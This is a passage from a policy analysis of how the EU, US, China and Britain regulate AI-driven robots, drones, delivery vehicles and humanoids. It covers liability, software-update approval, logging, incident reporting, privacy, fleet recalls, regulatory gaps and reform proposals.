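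If a robot films a visitor crying and uploads the video, it has not injured her under product-liability law. She would have to rely on privacy law.

### Can liability replace checks before sale?

Supporters of light rules can argue that companies already have a reason to make robots safe, because they will have to pay for injuries. Liability also applies to tasks that no regulator thought of, and it relies on the judgment of robot makers, who know more about their models than any official who might write a test.

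But companies respond only to the part of the harm they pay for. Suppose a company's robots scald 100 people a year, with average losses of €20,000. The total harm is €2 million. If one victim in five recovers their losses, the company pays €400,000. A €1 million safety improvement that prevented all the injuries would be well worth making, but the company would save money by leaving it out. A minor burn is often not worth a lawsuit. A start-up that expects to go bankrupt after a serious accident has even less reason to spend money on safety.

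Liability cases are also slow. More than six years passed between the Key Largo crash and the verdict. A company that replaces its model every three months would release about 25 versions in that time, so the court would be judging a version no longer in use.

Liability also works better when there are good safety rules. If a rule is clear, the visitor can more easily show that the company broke it. A risk assessment written before the sale can also serve as evidence, whether it mentions hot drinks or leaves them out. Liability can therefore add to the checks before sale, especially for unlisted tasks, but it is a poor substitute for those checks.

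### Does liability keep useful robots off the market?

Industry groups make the opposite complaint. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, describes verdicts like the one in *Benavides* as an "innovation tax". It notes that the plaintiffs claimed this car needed the three missing features because it had Autopilot, not that every car needed them. By that reasoning, the Chamber argues, Tesla could have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance, even though such systems may save lives. Juries may also judge an old design by today's technology.

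In Germany, the industry federation BDI objects to the new law on similar grounds. It wants courts to interpret the rules narrowly and protect trade secrets better, according to an entry in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister (2026).

A robot maker could respond to the scalding case by preventing its robots from making hot drinks. People with weak hands would then lose one of the most useful things a household robot can do, and might scald themselves lifting the kettle. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody sues a manufacturer over a robot that can't make tea.

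But the argument about features is weaker than it looks, because a product that takes over part of a job can create risks that a simpler one does not. Drivers may pay less attention when the car steers itself, so it is reasonable to expect that car to have more safeguards. A robot that hands out tea takes on the task of checking whether a guest is holding the cup, which nobody expects of a kettle. The law also already protects careful companies. Florida courts must judge a design by the state of the art when the company made the product, and the EU directive allows a defence for undiscoverable defects.

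There is little evidence that liability drives useful products off the market. The Chamber predicts in its brief that manufacturers will abandon safety technology, but it doesn't name one that did so because of this verdict. Tesla has since put driverless Cybercabs on the road in Austin. But a $243 million judgment, which a company of Tesla's size can survive, would put a small robot maker out of business.

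The industry's most convincing argument is that damages are unpredictable. The punitive damages in *Benavides* were nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation, and a company can't easily plan or insure for a sum like that. It can much more easily plan for an obligation to pay the visitor's medical bills and six weeks' wages. If that obligation is enough to make a company test its robots properly before letting them handle boiling water, the delay benefits people who would otherwise have been exposed to inadequately tested robots.

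## Who can see and correct what a robot does after it is sold?

A robot that injures someone may be running a newer AI model than the one its maker assessed before the sale. Someone has to decide whether the new version needs another assessment, record what the robot does, find out about injuries and, if every robot running that version has the same fault, stop the others. Regulators have powers to do this for cars and, to a lesser extent, for drones. With humanoids, often only the maker can see a problem or fix it quickly.

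### Which updates need a new approval?

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which the EU applies to new cars, requires a carmaker to have an approved system for managing software updates, whether they are installed remotely or by cable in a garage. The carmaker must check whether each update affects the vehicle's type approval or requires an extension of it, according to the software company itemis. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, names ISO 24089 as the technical standard that most closely matches the regulation.

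A carmaker can fix a frozen radio with a software update without seeking approval, but it would normally need an extension of the car's type approval to install a new neural network for driving. The carmaker first decides for itself whether an update needs an extension, so if it wrongly treats an update as minor, the authority may never examine that update.

China has been tightening its rules. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* describes a joint notice of February 2025 on approvals, recalls and remote updates for cars with driver assistance. A draft that followed in August would bar carmakers from sending out an update without first filing it with the authorities, releasing software without thorough testing, or using updates to conceal defects, according to Yicai Global's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected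 Vehicle Control*. If a carmaker conceals a defect by silently patching it, owners and investigators don't learn what caused the earlier crashes. In the United States, carmakers need no approval before an update, but they must still meet the federal standards.

Aviation law regulates the drone and its use separately. An EU operator needs an updated authorisation before a significant change to its operation, and a drone with a type certificate needs approval for a major change to its design. Neither rule applies when a small drone in the open category gets better at choosing routes.

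For other robots in the EU, the main test is whether a change is a "substantial modification" under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation. Suppose the maker of the warehouse humanoid sends out a new model overnight that lets the robot carry open containers of liquid. The update is a substantial modification only if it meets three conditions:

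- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

Manufacturers plan their own updates, but the definition sets no deadline for that planning. If planning an update the day before release were enough, no manufacturer's update could ever count. A more sensible reading is that the manufacturer must have covered the change in its original risk assessment, though the text leaves this open.

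The third condition also fits errors of judgement poorly. If the robot might now spill acid, the best remedy may be a model that recognises acid and stops the robot from carrying it, which is neither a guard nor a way to keep the robot upright. A leak sensor wired into the safety controller would be a protective device, so whether the condition is met could depend on which remedy an engineer considers necessary.

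If the change does count, whoever made it takes on the manufacturer's duties and must carry out a new conformity assessment. This could apply to a logistics company that retrains the model on its own parcels, but not to a family that modifies its robot for its own use. If the change does not count, the manufacturer must still keep its declaration of conformity up to date, and any new robots it sells with the new model must comply. The regulation does not clearly require the manufacturer to reassess robots already in use.

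The AI Act's definition is wider and includes an unforeseen change to the purpose for which a high-risk system was assessed. A robot that learns a new kind of job overnight could well meet that definition. However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which moved AI rules for machines into machinery law, does not list the duty to reassess a modified system among the AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over.

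The same amendment may encourage makers to describe major updates as minor ones. For toys and other products still directly under the AI Act's high-risk rules, a model on sale before August 2028 can stay on sale without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly.

Neither the US nor Great Britain generally requires a new safety check when a maker updates a warehouse or household robot, although a British employer has to consider whether the robot still suits the work. China's binding rules on updates cover cars but not humanoids. Requiring a check before every update would leave a robot with a known security flaw vulnerable until the check was finished. The approval system for cars avoids much of that delay by requiring approval only for changes that affect what the authority assessed.

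### What makers must record, and for how long

Once a new version is running, investigators need to know what it did. The rules differ in what they record as well as in how long the record lasts:

| Machine | What the record covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery in the EU | Interventions and new versions of safety software | Five years after the upload |
| Machinery in the EU with a self-evolving control system | Decisions by software that performs a safety function | One year |
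| High-risk AI system under the AI Act | Events that help to identify risks | Six months |
| Drone in the EU's specific category | Flights and unusual occurrences | Three years |
| Driverless car on a road test in China | At least 90 seconds before a crash or failure | One year |

A maker could comply with both the one-year rule for machinery and the AI Act's six-month rule by keeping all records for a year, because six months is only a minimum, though Perlo and colleagues call the two rules contradictory. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Act's rule on keeping logs no longer applies to machinery, so the two rules no longer directly overlap. The Commission must write an equivalent into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, and it could choose one year for both kinds of record or leave two periods in the same law.

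A larger problem is that the records may leave out the model that made the mistake. Suppose the warehouse humanoid has a person detector that keeps learning and a frozen vision-language-action model (VLA) that performs no safety function. If the robot picks up acid instead of water, the maker must have kept the detector's decisions, but not necessarily the images and commands that led the VLA to choose the wrong container. The five-year log may omit the VLA too, because it lists only safety software. The robot must collect evidence of any change to its installed software, which could show that the VLA had changed but not what the robot saw, and the regulation doesn't say how long that evidence must be kept.

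Both machinery logs exist "exclusively" to show an authority, when it makes a reasoned request, that the machine complies. That limits their use for spying on workers, but it also means researchers have no right to search the logs for patterns across thousands of robots.

From 1 January 2027, a mandatory Chinese standard will require driver-assistance systems to record data, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). About 70% of new passenger cars in China have such systems, as Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reports, so the standard will produce a lot of evidence. China has only proposed an equivalent for humanoids. US federal rules specify what event data recorders must capture in cars that have them, but no equivalent rules exist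 for ground robots.

### Who hears about an accident

The most useful public record of accidents involving learned control comes from an order that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, first issued in 2021. It requires 106 named companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system (ADS) or Level 2 driver assistance was in use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a 2026 request to extend the reporting for three years, companies must report a crash within five days if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car struck a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies report many less serious ADS crashes monthly, such as those likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage.

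NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year of crashes involving automated driving systems. That figure doesn't measure how often the systems are at fault, because it includes cars that other drivers hit. The reports have helped the agency spot patterns, as intended. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after 22 reports of collisions or possible traffic violations, including cars that hit gates and chains. Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles a year later.

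NHTSA's crash-reporting order depends on companies reporting crashes in full. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA relaxed the deadline in 2025 because companies had to keep staff available at weekends to meet it, while its own follow-up often began several days later. That seems reasonable, but NHTSA also lost information by no longer requiring companies to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticises this second change and the failure to tackle underreporting. Consumer Reports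 still wants the programme to continue, and its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reports essential to NHTSA's work.

Other transport regulators also require accident reports or investigate accidents. A US drone pilot must report a serious injury, or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property, to the Federal Aviation Administration within ten days. For most small drones, the EU requires a report only when someone is killed or seriously injured or a crewed aircraft is involved. China's rules for testing driverless cars give companies 24 hours to report serious crashes. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates some drone accidents and publishes its findings without assigning blame. The Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors to do similar work on self-driving cars, but that part of the system is not yet running.

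The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone dies. EU machinery law is due to gain an equivalent requirement. These rules will help only if the robot's AI counts as high-risk, which is doubtful for a vision-language-action (VLA) model that does not learn after sale and that no protective measure relies on.

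Existing reporting systems record some injuries caused by humanoids. US employers must report a worker's death within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24, and British employers have similar duties. American consumers can post complaints about household products in a public database, and EU manufacturers must report serious accidents with consumer products. But these systems sort injuries by employer or product, and don't require anyone to report which model version the robot was running, what someone had told it to do or how many near misses came before. Much of what the public knows about humanoid accidents, such as the kick in Xinjiang, comes from bystanders' videos.

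### What governments cannot count

Even with a complete list of injuries, regulators could not calculate an injury rate without knowing how many robots are at work, for how many hours and on which tasks. NHTSA's crash order has a similar weakness, because it does not collect data on the miles each fleet drives.

Liu calls this problem "observational lag", the delay before public bodies can reliably see where robots are working and what effect they have. Existing statistics count industrial robots per 10,000 factory workers, but don't show which robots run on general AI models or which tasks they have taken over. In Liu's example, robots start moving goods in a warehouse while people continue to pick and pack them. Nobody loses a job, so employment figures don't show that the work has changed. Liu argues that the lag makes other risks worse, because governments can't respond to injuries, job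 losses or concentrated power until they can see them.

The argument is persuasive about the missing data but weaker on how urgent the problem is. Liu acknowledges that sparse data do not prove that the robots are spreading quickly, and that the cost of buying, certifying and installing them may slow their spread. The paper is also mainly about work. Figures on wages and hours would show whether a robot had changed someone's job, but not whether it had nearly injured them.

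Makers may already have much of the missing information. A company that runs its robots' model in the cloud can count their hours and log the instructions they receive. For those robots, the lag exists mostly because companies have no duty to share the figures. China's voluntary identity codes are a partial exception, since they allow registered humanoids to be counted, but they do not show what each robot does.

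### Who is watching through the cameras?

Makers can sometimes see far more than they need. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, it said its staff could operate the robot remotely, with the owner's permission, to do chores it had not learned. A remote operator can free a stuck robot and produce training data at the same time, but also sees the inside of someone's home.

In 2020, test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum took pictures in people's homes, including one of a woman on a toilet. Contractors who labelled the pictures to train AI shared some of them in online groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the people testing the robots had agreed to the data collection, but they are unlikely to have expected contractors to share the pictures online.

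The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart largely exempt a family that uses a robot for purely household purposes, but not the company that receives the video. The company needs a legal basis for processing the video, must tell people what it collects and must keep the data secure. If an operator in another country watches a kitchen in Lyon, the company may also have to meet the rules on sending data abroad. Guests are a harder case than owners because they haven't agreed to anything. Perlo and colleagues point out that in public places it may be unclear who controls a robot's data or how a passer-by could opt out.

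Chinese law likewise exempts the family but not the maker. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection depends on state laws and on the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2023, the commission accused the doorbell company Ring of letting employees and contractors view customers' private videos, and Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million.

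Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let users obtain data that their connected products generate. An owner could use this data to find out when a robot was recording, but that would not stop an operator from watching.

Remote operation also poses physical risks that privacy law does not address. The EU Machinery Regulation says an operator must be able to make sure from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, unless the machine prevents starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to move. An operator who sees only through the robot's head camera could miss a toddler behind its legs. A lost connection must not create a hazard either, which is hard to ensure if the robot is lifting a kettle at the time. None of the four jurisdictions has a licence for operating a household robot remotely, although many drone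 pilots need a licence to fly.

### Stopping the whole fleet

If a flaw affects every copy of a model, authorities need to act on all of them, and they can do this quickly when the robots operate under a permit that can be suspended. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after the San Francisco accident, and Cruise soon paused its driverless service across the country. Aviation authorities can also suspend a drone operator's authorisation. Household humanoids have no operating permit, so authorities can't stop them this way.

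The usual alternative is a recall. In the United States, a recalled car can be fixed with a remote software update, as robotaxis often are. In China, recalls over driver-assistance problems covered 2.56 million vehicles in 2024, 23% of that year's total, according to China Daily's *China stepping up strategic push into smart mobility*. The EU's Machinery Regulation defines a recall as a measure to get the product back from users, so a remote fix would instead be a "corrective action". EU authorities can order either, and the manufacturer, importer and distributor must also act if they learn that a machine does not comply.

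The European Union also requires that self-evolving machines can be corrected "at all times" so that they stay safe. Perlo and colleagues ask whether this means adjusting a robot's actions as it moves or sending it a new model, and who would do the monitoring. The rule requires only that correction be possible and gives authorities no way to stop a robot themselves, so they have to order a company to act.

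The company that receives the order may not control the robots. If a separate firm runs the model in the cloud, that firm could stop every robot within seconds. But it has no duties under the Machinery Regulation if its model performs no safety function. The authority would then have to order the robot maker to act, and the maker would have to rely on its contract with that firm.

A fleet-wide stop can be dangerous. If thousands of humanoids lost power at once, they would fall over, some while holding a hot pan or helping somebody out of a chair. The order would need to let each robot put down its load and sit before shutting off, and the maker would have to build and test that procedure in advance. Robots that run their model on board and rarely connect to the internet might not receive the command. For those, the authority would have to rely on owners reading a recall notice.

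## Where do these regimes leave general-purpose robots uncovered, and what would cover them?

Suppose a company trains one robot foundation model, freezes it and sells it in four machines. One is a delivery drone that carries medical supplies across a suburb, out of its pilot's sight. The others are a driverless van, a six-wheeled robot that delivers groceries along the pavement, and a humanoid for the home. This is plausible, since Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day* (2025) reports that the Chinese carmaker XPeng announced a single model, VLA 2.0, for its cars, robotaxis, humanoids and "flying cars".

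### Who checks what

The table shows who must check each robot before it starts work, under the law as of December 2026. "Body" means the hardware and its conventional controls, "model" means how the robot decides what to do, and "task" means whether this robot may do this job in this place. "Maker" means the company checks its own product and no outsider has to review the result.

| | Robot | Body | Model | Task |
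|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Drone | EASA | EASA, as part of the design | National aviation authority |
| | Van | National approval authority | Same authority, through the driving | National and regional authorities |
| | Pavement robot | Maker; in some countries also a road authority | Maker | Road authorities |
| | Humanoid | Maker | Maker | Maker, by declaring a purpose |
| US | Drone | FAA, when it gives permission | No separate check | FAA |
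| | Van | Maker | Maker; some states require a permit | States |
| | Pavement robot | Maker, within state limits on size and speed | Nobody | States and cities |
| | Humanoid | FCC, for radio and origin only | Nobody | Nobody |
| China | Drone up to 25 kg | Maker, against mandatory standards | Same standards, one function at a time | Air authorities, for flights that need an application |
| | Van | Industry ministry | Cities, through trials | Cities |
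| | Pavement robot | Maker; some cities | No mandatory test | Some cities |
| | Humanoid | Maker | Maker; voluntary tests from April 2027 | Nobody |
| Great Britain | Drone | CAA, from the operator's evidence | CAA, in the same assessment | CAA |
| | Van | Vehicle Certification Agency | Government, once the 2024 Act is fully running | Government, by licensing the operator under the same Act |
| | Pavement robot | Maker | Maker | Unclear; councils by agreement |
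| | Humanoid | Maker | Maker | Maker, by declaring a purpose |

No authority examines how the model behaves in all four bodies. EASA might check how it picks a route, and a vehicle authority might check how it drives, but neither would check how it carries a hot pan. The model gets the most scrutiny in the van and the least in the humanoid, even though the humanoid has to make far more kinds of decisions.

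Even with approval, the van may not be allowed on the road. Its maker can already get EU approval, but few member states have traffic rules that allow driverless vehicles, according to a reply to an MEP's question, published by EFA (2026), the European driving schools' association. Simmons & Simmons' *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the rules "relatively patchwork".

### No category, or several

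In *Mobile Robots on Sidewalks*, Thiel, Ziegenbein and colleagues (2023) describe building two delivery robots and working out with German authorities what it would take to run them on the pavements of Lauenburg. German law treats almost any powered land vehicle that doesn't run on tracks as a motor vehicle, but no EU vehicle class fits a small robot. The inspectors had to list the lack of a driver's seat as a deviation from the rules. A robot that can't exceed 6 km/h doesn't need registration or compulsory insurance, but it still needs an exemption to use the pavement, because vehicles must use the road.

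The law is less clear in Britain, even on whether pavement robots count as motor vehicles. In a letter, *Lord Hendy to Baroness Boycott on pavement robots*, a transport minister wrote that they probably do if their makers intend them for the road, which legally includes the pavement, though no court had tested the point. In May, another minister told Parliament that the government had approved no pavement-robot operations and that the law did not give businesses enough certainty to invest (Lightwood, 2026, *Delivery Services*).

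Pavement robots are operating anyway in Sheffield, Leeds, Barnsley, Cambridge, Bristol and Milton Keynes, according to the walking charity Living Streets, which reports at least one case in which the local authority had no notice. Some robots may soon operate off the pavement too. CMS describes a trial in Milton Keynes and Bristol of four-legged delivery robots that can climb stairs. The government has promised a new class of low-speed vehicle that would include pavement robots, but has set no date.

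In the US, by contrast, several authorities share responsibility for humanoid robots in the home, and none is in charge. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) lists the consumer-safety, trade, standards and workplace agencies, along with state attorneys general and privacy regulators.

Rules written for such robots can also leave some of them out. Alden and Michael point out in *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* that the GUARD Act's definition covers robots that move on two or four limbs. It leaves out robots with two arms on a wheeled base, such as Sunday's laundry-folding Memo, although these carry the same security risks. It would also leave out six-legged robots.

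In Europe, the boundary between machinery and medical devices causes a similar problem. Sidley's *The EU AI Act’s Machinery Exemption* (2026) asks where machinery AI ends and medical-device AI begins in a surgical robot. A humanoid home robot that gives a patient pills and helps them out of bed might raise the same question.

In all of these cases, the law is unclear rather than absent. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in Tech Monitor, has long resisted "this notion that there's no law" for automated machines. He says many rules apply to delivery robots indirectly, and often ambiguously. The ambiguity still does harm, because a council that doesn't know whether it may stop a robot will probably leave it alone.

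### What the van's examiners learn stays with the van

Suppose the shared model sometimes mistakes a person lying down for a pile of clothes. The van's examiners put a dummy on a test track, find the fault and refuse approval. The company retrains the van's version and applies again.

No rule in any of the four jurisdictions clearly requires the company to tell the humanoid's maker what the examiners found, and none requires anyone to test the humanoid with an elderly man who has fallen on his kitchen floor. If the maker learns of the fault another way, European and British product law requires it to act. But the regulators with power over the humanoid don't know about the fault, because a different regulator found it, and that regulator has no power over the humanoid.

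No law covers this, though some rules come close. Freshfields notes that the EU's duties on general-purpose AI models can apply to a model inside a robot that is not itself high-risk, but those duties mainly require documentation. China's plan for humanoid standards includes specifications for vision-language-action models (VLAs), according to the trade site Robot Today, but the plan is not binding and would not help with the van.

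A developer could rightly object that testing a model without a body makes little sense, because the same weights may steer a van well and a robotic hand badly. That is a reason to keep the tests for each body, but it doesn't justify keeping the results apart.

### "Household chores"

The drone and the van have one specific purpose, which is to deliver parcels. The humanoid's maker declares a much broader one, "household chores". Its owner might ask it to fit a child seat in the family car. If the robot threads the belt through the wrong slot, the seat could look secure until the car brakes hard.

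In the EU and Great Britain, the weakness is enforcement. The maker's risk assessment should cover the possibility that a robot fits a child seat badly, but normally no outsider reads the assessment before an accident. In the United States, no federal rule requires such an assessment. China's general duty to make products safe is unclear here because it does not set out how to assess open-ended tasks.

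It is also unclear who could do the checking. Perlo and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locking mechanisms, to evaluate a robot that reasons about what to do. In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Tobias Mahler welcomes the Machinery Regulation's attention to autonomy but finds that the regulation itself does not cover robots comprehensively.

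### Rules that have not started

If two identical warehouse humanoids went on the EU market on 19 and 20 January 2027, only the second would have to meet the new rules on learning machines and tampering. The AI requirements due by August 2028 would not cover either robot when it went on sale, and both might still be in use in 2035.

The Automated Vehicles Act, which would cover the British van, is not yet fully in force. These gaps are temporary and will close if regulators keep to their dates, but they may not, as the EU has already postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk products once. The American proposal on drone flights beyond the operator's sight and China's nine mandatory humanoid standards are further off, because neither government has adopted them.

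### One fault in four sets of records

In the US, a crash involving the van is reported to the road-safety regulator, and one involving the drone to the aviation regulator. The humanoid's maker may have to report an accident to the consumer-safety agency. An accident involving the pavement robot may be reported to a city or not be reported at all. None of these authorities has to share accident reports with the others, and most accident forms have no field for the model version.

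Suppose each of the four fleets normally has four collisions a year, and a new version of the model doubles that to eight. An agency that watches one fleet can't conclude much, because if collisions happen independently, a fleet that averages four will have eight or more by chance about one year in 20. Somebody who could see all four fleets would count 32 collisions instead of 16, and chance alone would produce a total that high about once in 3,600 years.

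Governance is absent for faults that cross sectors, although Liu describes the overall state of robot regulation as a mismatch among governance functions rather than an absence of governance. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots run by foundation models, lists weak evidence about accountability among the field's main limitations, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) calls for standardised incident reporting.

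### Is it enough to enforce the law there is?

There is a reasonable case for leaving the law alone. Europe already requires consumer products to be safe, including in how they learn, and holds companies liable for defective software. A new statute would take years and might by then describe a kind of robot that nobody sells. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) argues that existing and forthcoming product law is largely sufficient for robots that act within a bounded setting, if regulators add compulsory audits of the algorithms and clear standards for foreseeable behaviour. The van and the drone both fit that description well.

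The German machinery federation VDMA holds a version of this view. It wants manufacturers to keep assessing most of their own products, but would require companies with repeated safety violations to use a notified body.

However, a company becomes a repeat offender only after someone catches it. A robot's bad decision leaves no broken part to find, and American inspectors have no compulsory safety file to request. European and British authorities can already request makers' risk assessments. Because a few makers dominate the humanoid market, the authorities could start with a dozen files and read each one carefully.

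That would help a good deal with "household chores" in Europe, but not with a fault that the van's examiners found, because there is no duty to enforce.

*Beyond Tools and Persons* makes an exception for robots that form relationships with people, and a home humanoid may well become one. For these robots it proposes duties of care, disclosure of what the robot remembers, and minimum standards for continuity of service. If a company switches off an elderly woman's companion robot because the product line loses money, she suffers a real loss that product-safety law was not written to prevent. The paper even proposes giving the robot limited "operational rights" to protect her interests. It would be simpler to require the company to give notice and keep the service running for a set time.

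### Certification and model documentation

To address untested models and open-ended tasks, Perlo and colleagues want governments to require robots to pass safety evaluations before public use. Each robot would come with a "model card" listing its training data, its safety test results, the settings it was designed for and the precautions its developers took. Authorities could then confine the robot to those settings and audit the company. The tests would vary with the risk, so a robotic toy would face lighter ones than a driverless limousine.

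The strongest objection to certification is that no test yet predicts whether a robot will do housework safely. A certificate could reassure buyers without protecting them, and it would be out of date after the next software update. The process would also favour large companies, which can more easily afford it.

The reply is to certify a few chores at a time, such as folding laundry. For updates, Ingold would borrow from American medical-device regulation, which lets manufacturers get defined kinds of change approved in advance. The humanoid's manufacturer might be allowed to retrain it on new fabrics if it still passed the same tests, but need fresh approval before it handled medicines. Perlo and colleagues also mention a stricter option, allowing only robots quantifiably proven safe, which on present evidence would effectively ban general-purpose humanoids from homes.

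Ingold would make companies that follow an established safety framework liable only for negligence, while others faced strict liability. That gives makers a reason to take part, but the visitor scalded by a robot's tea would then have to prove negligence against the companies best able to document their care. It would be better to reward them in a way that doesn't make it harder for her to get compensation, such as cheaper insurance.

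Model cards are useful even without certification. For instance, a company planning to use Google DeepMind's on-device model in a wheeled robot needs to know that the tests mainly used stationary robots. But a card contains only the developer's own claims, so its value depends on whether anyone audits them.

Market pressure may not make robots safe, though some companies would argue that it will because people won't buy a robot that hurts children. Perlo and colleagues accept that safety can be a selling point, as privacy has been for Apple, but they expect the race to ship products to work against it. Buyers also can't compare injury rates, because nobody publishes them.

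### Duties for whoever is in control

The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reports that people at a summit in Singapore worried about responsibility being split among AI developers, robot makers, chip suppliers and platform companies. Liu would give each of these groups duties that match what it controls.

The shared model's developer would keep a list of which makers use which version, and warn all of them when anyone finds a serious fault. Each maker would test the model in its own machine, and the delivery company would report incidents. When the van's examiners discovered that the model fails to detect people lying down, the developer would warn the humanoid's maker, without any regulator having to act outside its remit.

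Developers can fairly object that they don't know every machine their model ends up in. Some developers are abroad, and some have published their weights for anyone to download. Liu replies that nobody should be jointly liable for everything. Liu would base each firm's duties on the decisions it makes and apply them mainly to selling or using robots in a country, wherever the supplier is based. A humanoid maker that builds on published weights would then have to find out about known faults itself, because the model's developer would owe it nothing. This would work only if each robot carried a record of its model version and components, similar to the component lists that some industries already keep for software.

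Liu would also require large operators, integrators and platform companies in the most affected sectors to file regular reports. The minimum contents are:

- the robot and its model version
- the firms that supplied and integrated it
- the site, the kinds of task and the hours of operation
- important changes to how people work, with aggregate figures on the workforce

Including hours in the report would finally let a regulator calculate an injury rate. But Liu designed the scheme mainly to track effects on jobs, so it needs additions to serve as a safety system. Ingold's list of reportable events would supply most of them: injuries, near misses, privacy violations, unexpected autonomous behaviour and cyberattacks.

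Companies will object to the cost and to revealing their business to rivals, and they may manipulate the figures. Liu would scale the duty to the size and risk of the deployment, protect commercial data and have third parties verify the robots' logs. Reporting on robots in homes raises a harder objection, because a list of sites and tasks would show who has a robot and what it does for them. For home robots, the maker should report totals by region and model version, without addresses, which would still let a regulator spot faults in a particular version.

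### Somebody to stand in for the operator

British law holds a named company responsible in place of the driver when a car drives itself. Perlo and colleagues see this as a useful precedent for other robots. It would help where a robot falls between categories, because the authorities would at least know which company to contact. But they also see that it would be harder to apply to home care and teaching robots, which lack the long history that carmakers and road regulators could build on.

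A driver has hundreds of legal duties to hand over, but a person who does the washing-up has hardly any, so a company standing in for that person would have little to take on. Makers might also respond to such a role by leaving the market or charging much more for the robot.

The rules could begin by requiring one company to answer for each household robot's behaviour, keep its records, respond to its alerts and be able to bring the whole fleet to a safe stop. None of this depends on a householder's legal duties, and a competent maker should already be doing it. For the shared model, the responsible company would naturally be the firm that decides when each robot receives a new version. The humanoid's maker should not be allowed to take that role if it can't get the cloud company to halt a bad model.

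### Approval one task at a time

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, distinguish what a robot is able to do from what it is permitted to do. They propose checking the model, then the complete robot, then granting permission for one robot to do one kind of task at one site. In their example, a care-home resident says "Give me my insulin". The robot may be able to fetch it, but should recognise that medication is outside its permission, decline politely and call a nurse.

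The permission sets a level of autonomy, with limits that depend on the robot and the job. Our frozen model could reach the second-highest level, but a robot that learns on site is capped one level lower. Helping somebody to stand requires live supervision, however capable the robot is. A minor injury or a near miss suspends the permission automatically, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it.

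Before taking a fairly independent care-home role that involves no physical assistance, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours on that kind of task at that site. It would have to average no more than 0.25 necessary human interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. Any injury or near miss would have to be resolved.

The main objection to the 400-hour requirement is that it provides weak evidence of safety, yet would be far too heavy for a home. By the 3/n rule, 400 hours without an injury shows with 95% confidence only that the robot injures someone less than once in about 133 hours. Eide and Holt don't let evidence from institutions count in homes. If a household had to supervise 400 hours for each of 30 tasks, and the robot worked two hours a day, this would take more than 16 years. The scheme also requires a named responsible person at every site, which a hospital can provide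 more easily than a family.

Eide and Holt acknowledge that their proposed thresholds lack empirical validation. They work for Wybe Labs, which developed two of the scheme's three layers and so has an interest in its adoption.

Despite this arithmetic, a regulator could still approve laundry for a type of robot in a type of home, using evidence from the whole fleet, and keep site-by-site approval for hospitals and warehouses. Automatic suspension is useful even if the entry threshold is rough. Approving specific tasks would also require the maker to say which chores it means by "household chores".

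### A lead regulator

For the United States, Ingold suggests either putting an existing agency in charge or creating something like a "National Robotics Safety Board". Perlo and colleagues ask more generally who should be in charge, and suggest that national AI safety institutes could host a robot testing laboratory.

Existing regulators should keep their current roles, mainly because a single regulator would know less about flying than the aviation authority and less about roads than the vehicle authority. Simply adding a lead regulator alongside them would give drone makers one more office to satisfy. The lead regulator would instead do the work nobody does now: collect accident reports by model version, pass each sector's findings to the others, and decide who handles a robot that fits no existing category.

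It would need to define which robots it covers. Alden and Michael advise regulating "autonomy, not anatomy", which would bring the wheeled two-armed robots back in. But autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger, because a robot vacuum does its whole job unsupervised and can barely hurt anyone. Ingold's tiers combine autonomy with physical ability and put care humanoids at the top. The definition would also have to include weight and speed, because Ingold puts delivery robots in the same tier as vacuums, which can't be right for the 250 kg machines that Pennsylvania allows on its pavements.

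Ingold concedes that the current administration is unlikely to create new federal safety rules. Industry has somewhat different aims. Jason Fiorillo, the chief lawyer of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, asked Congress in June to pass the National Commission on Robotics Act (*Testimony of Jason Fiorillo*, 2026). The commission would recommend policies to help the industry grow. Fiorillo also wants a risk-based federal framework that overrides state rules on safety standards, testing and commercial deployment.

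One national rulebook would be easier to follow than fifty state ones, and it could be stricter than most of them. But if Congress overrides the states before a federal safety test exists, home humanoid robots won't have to pass any safety test.

### Trials before rules

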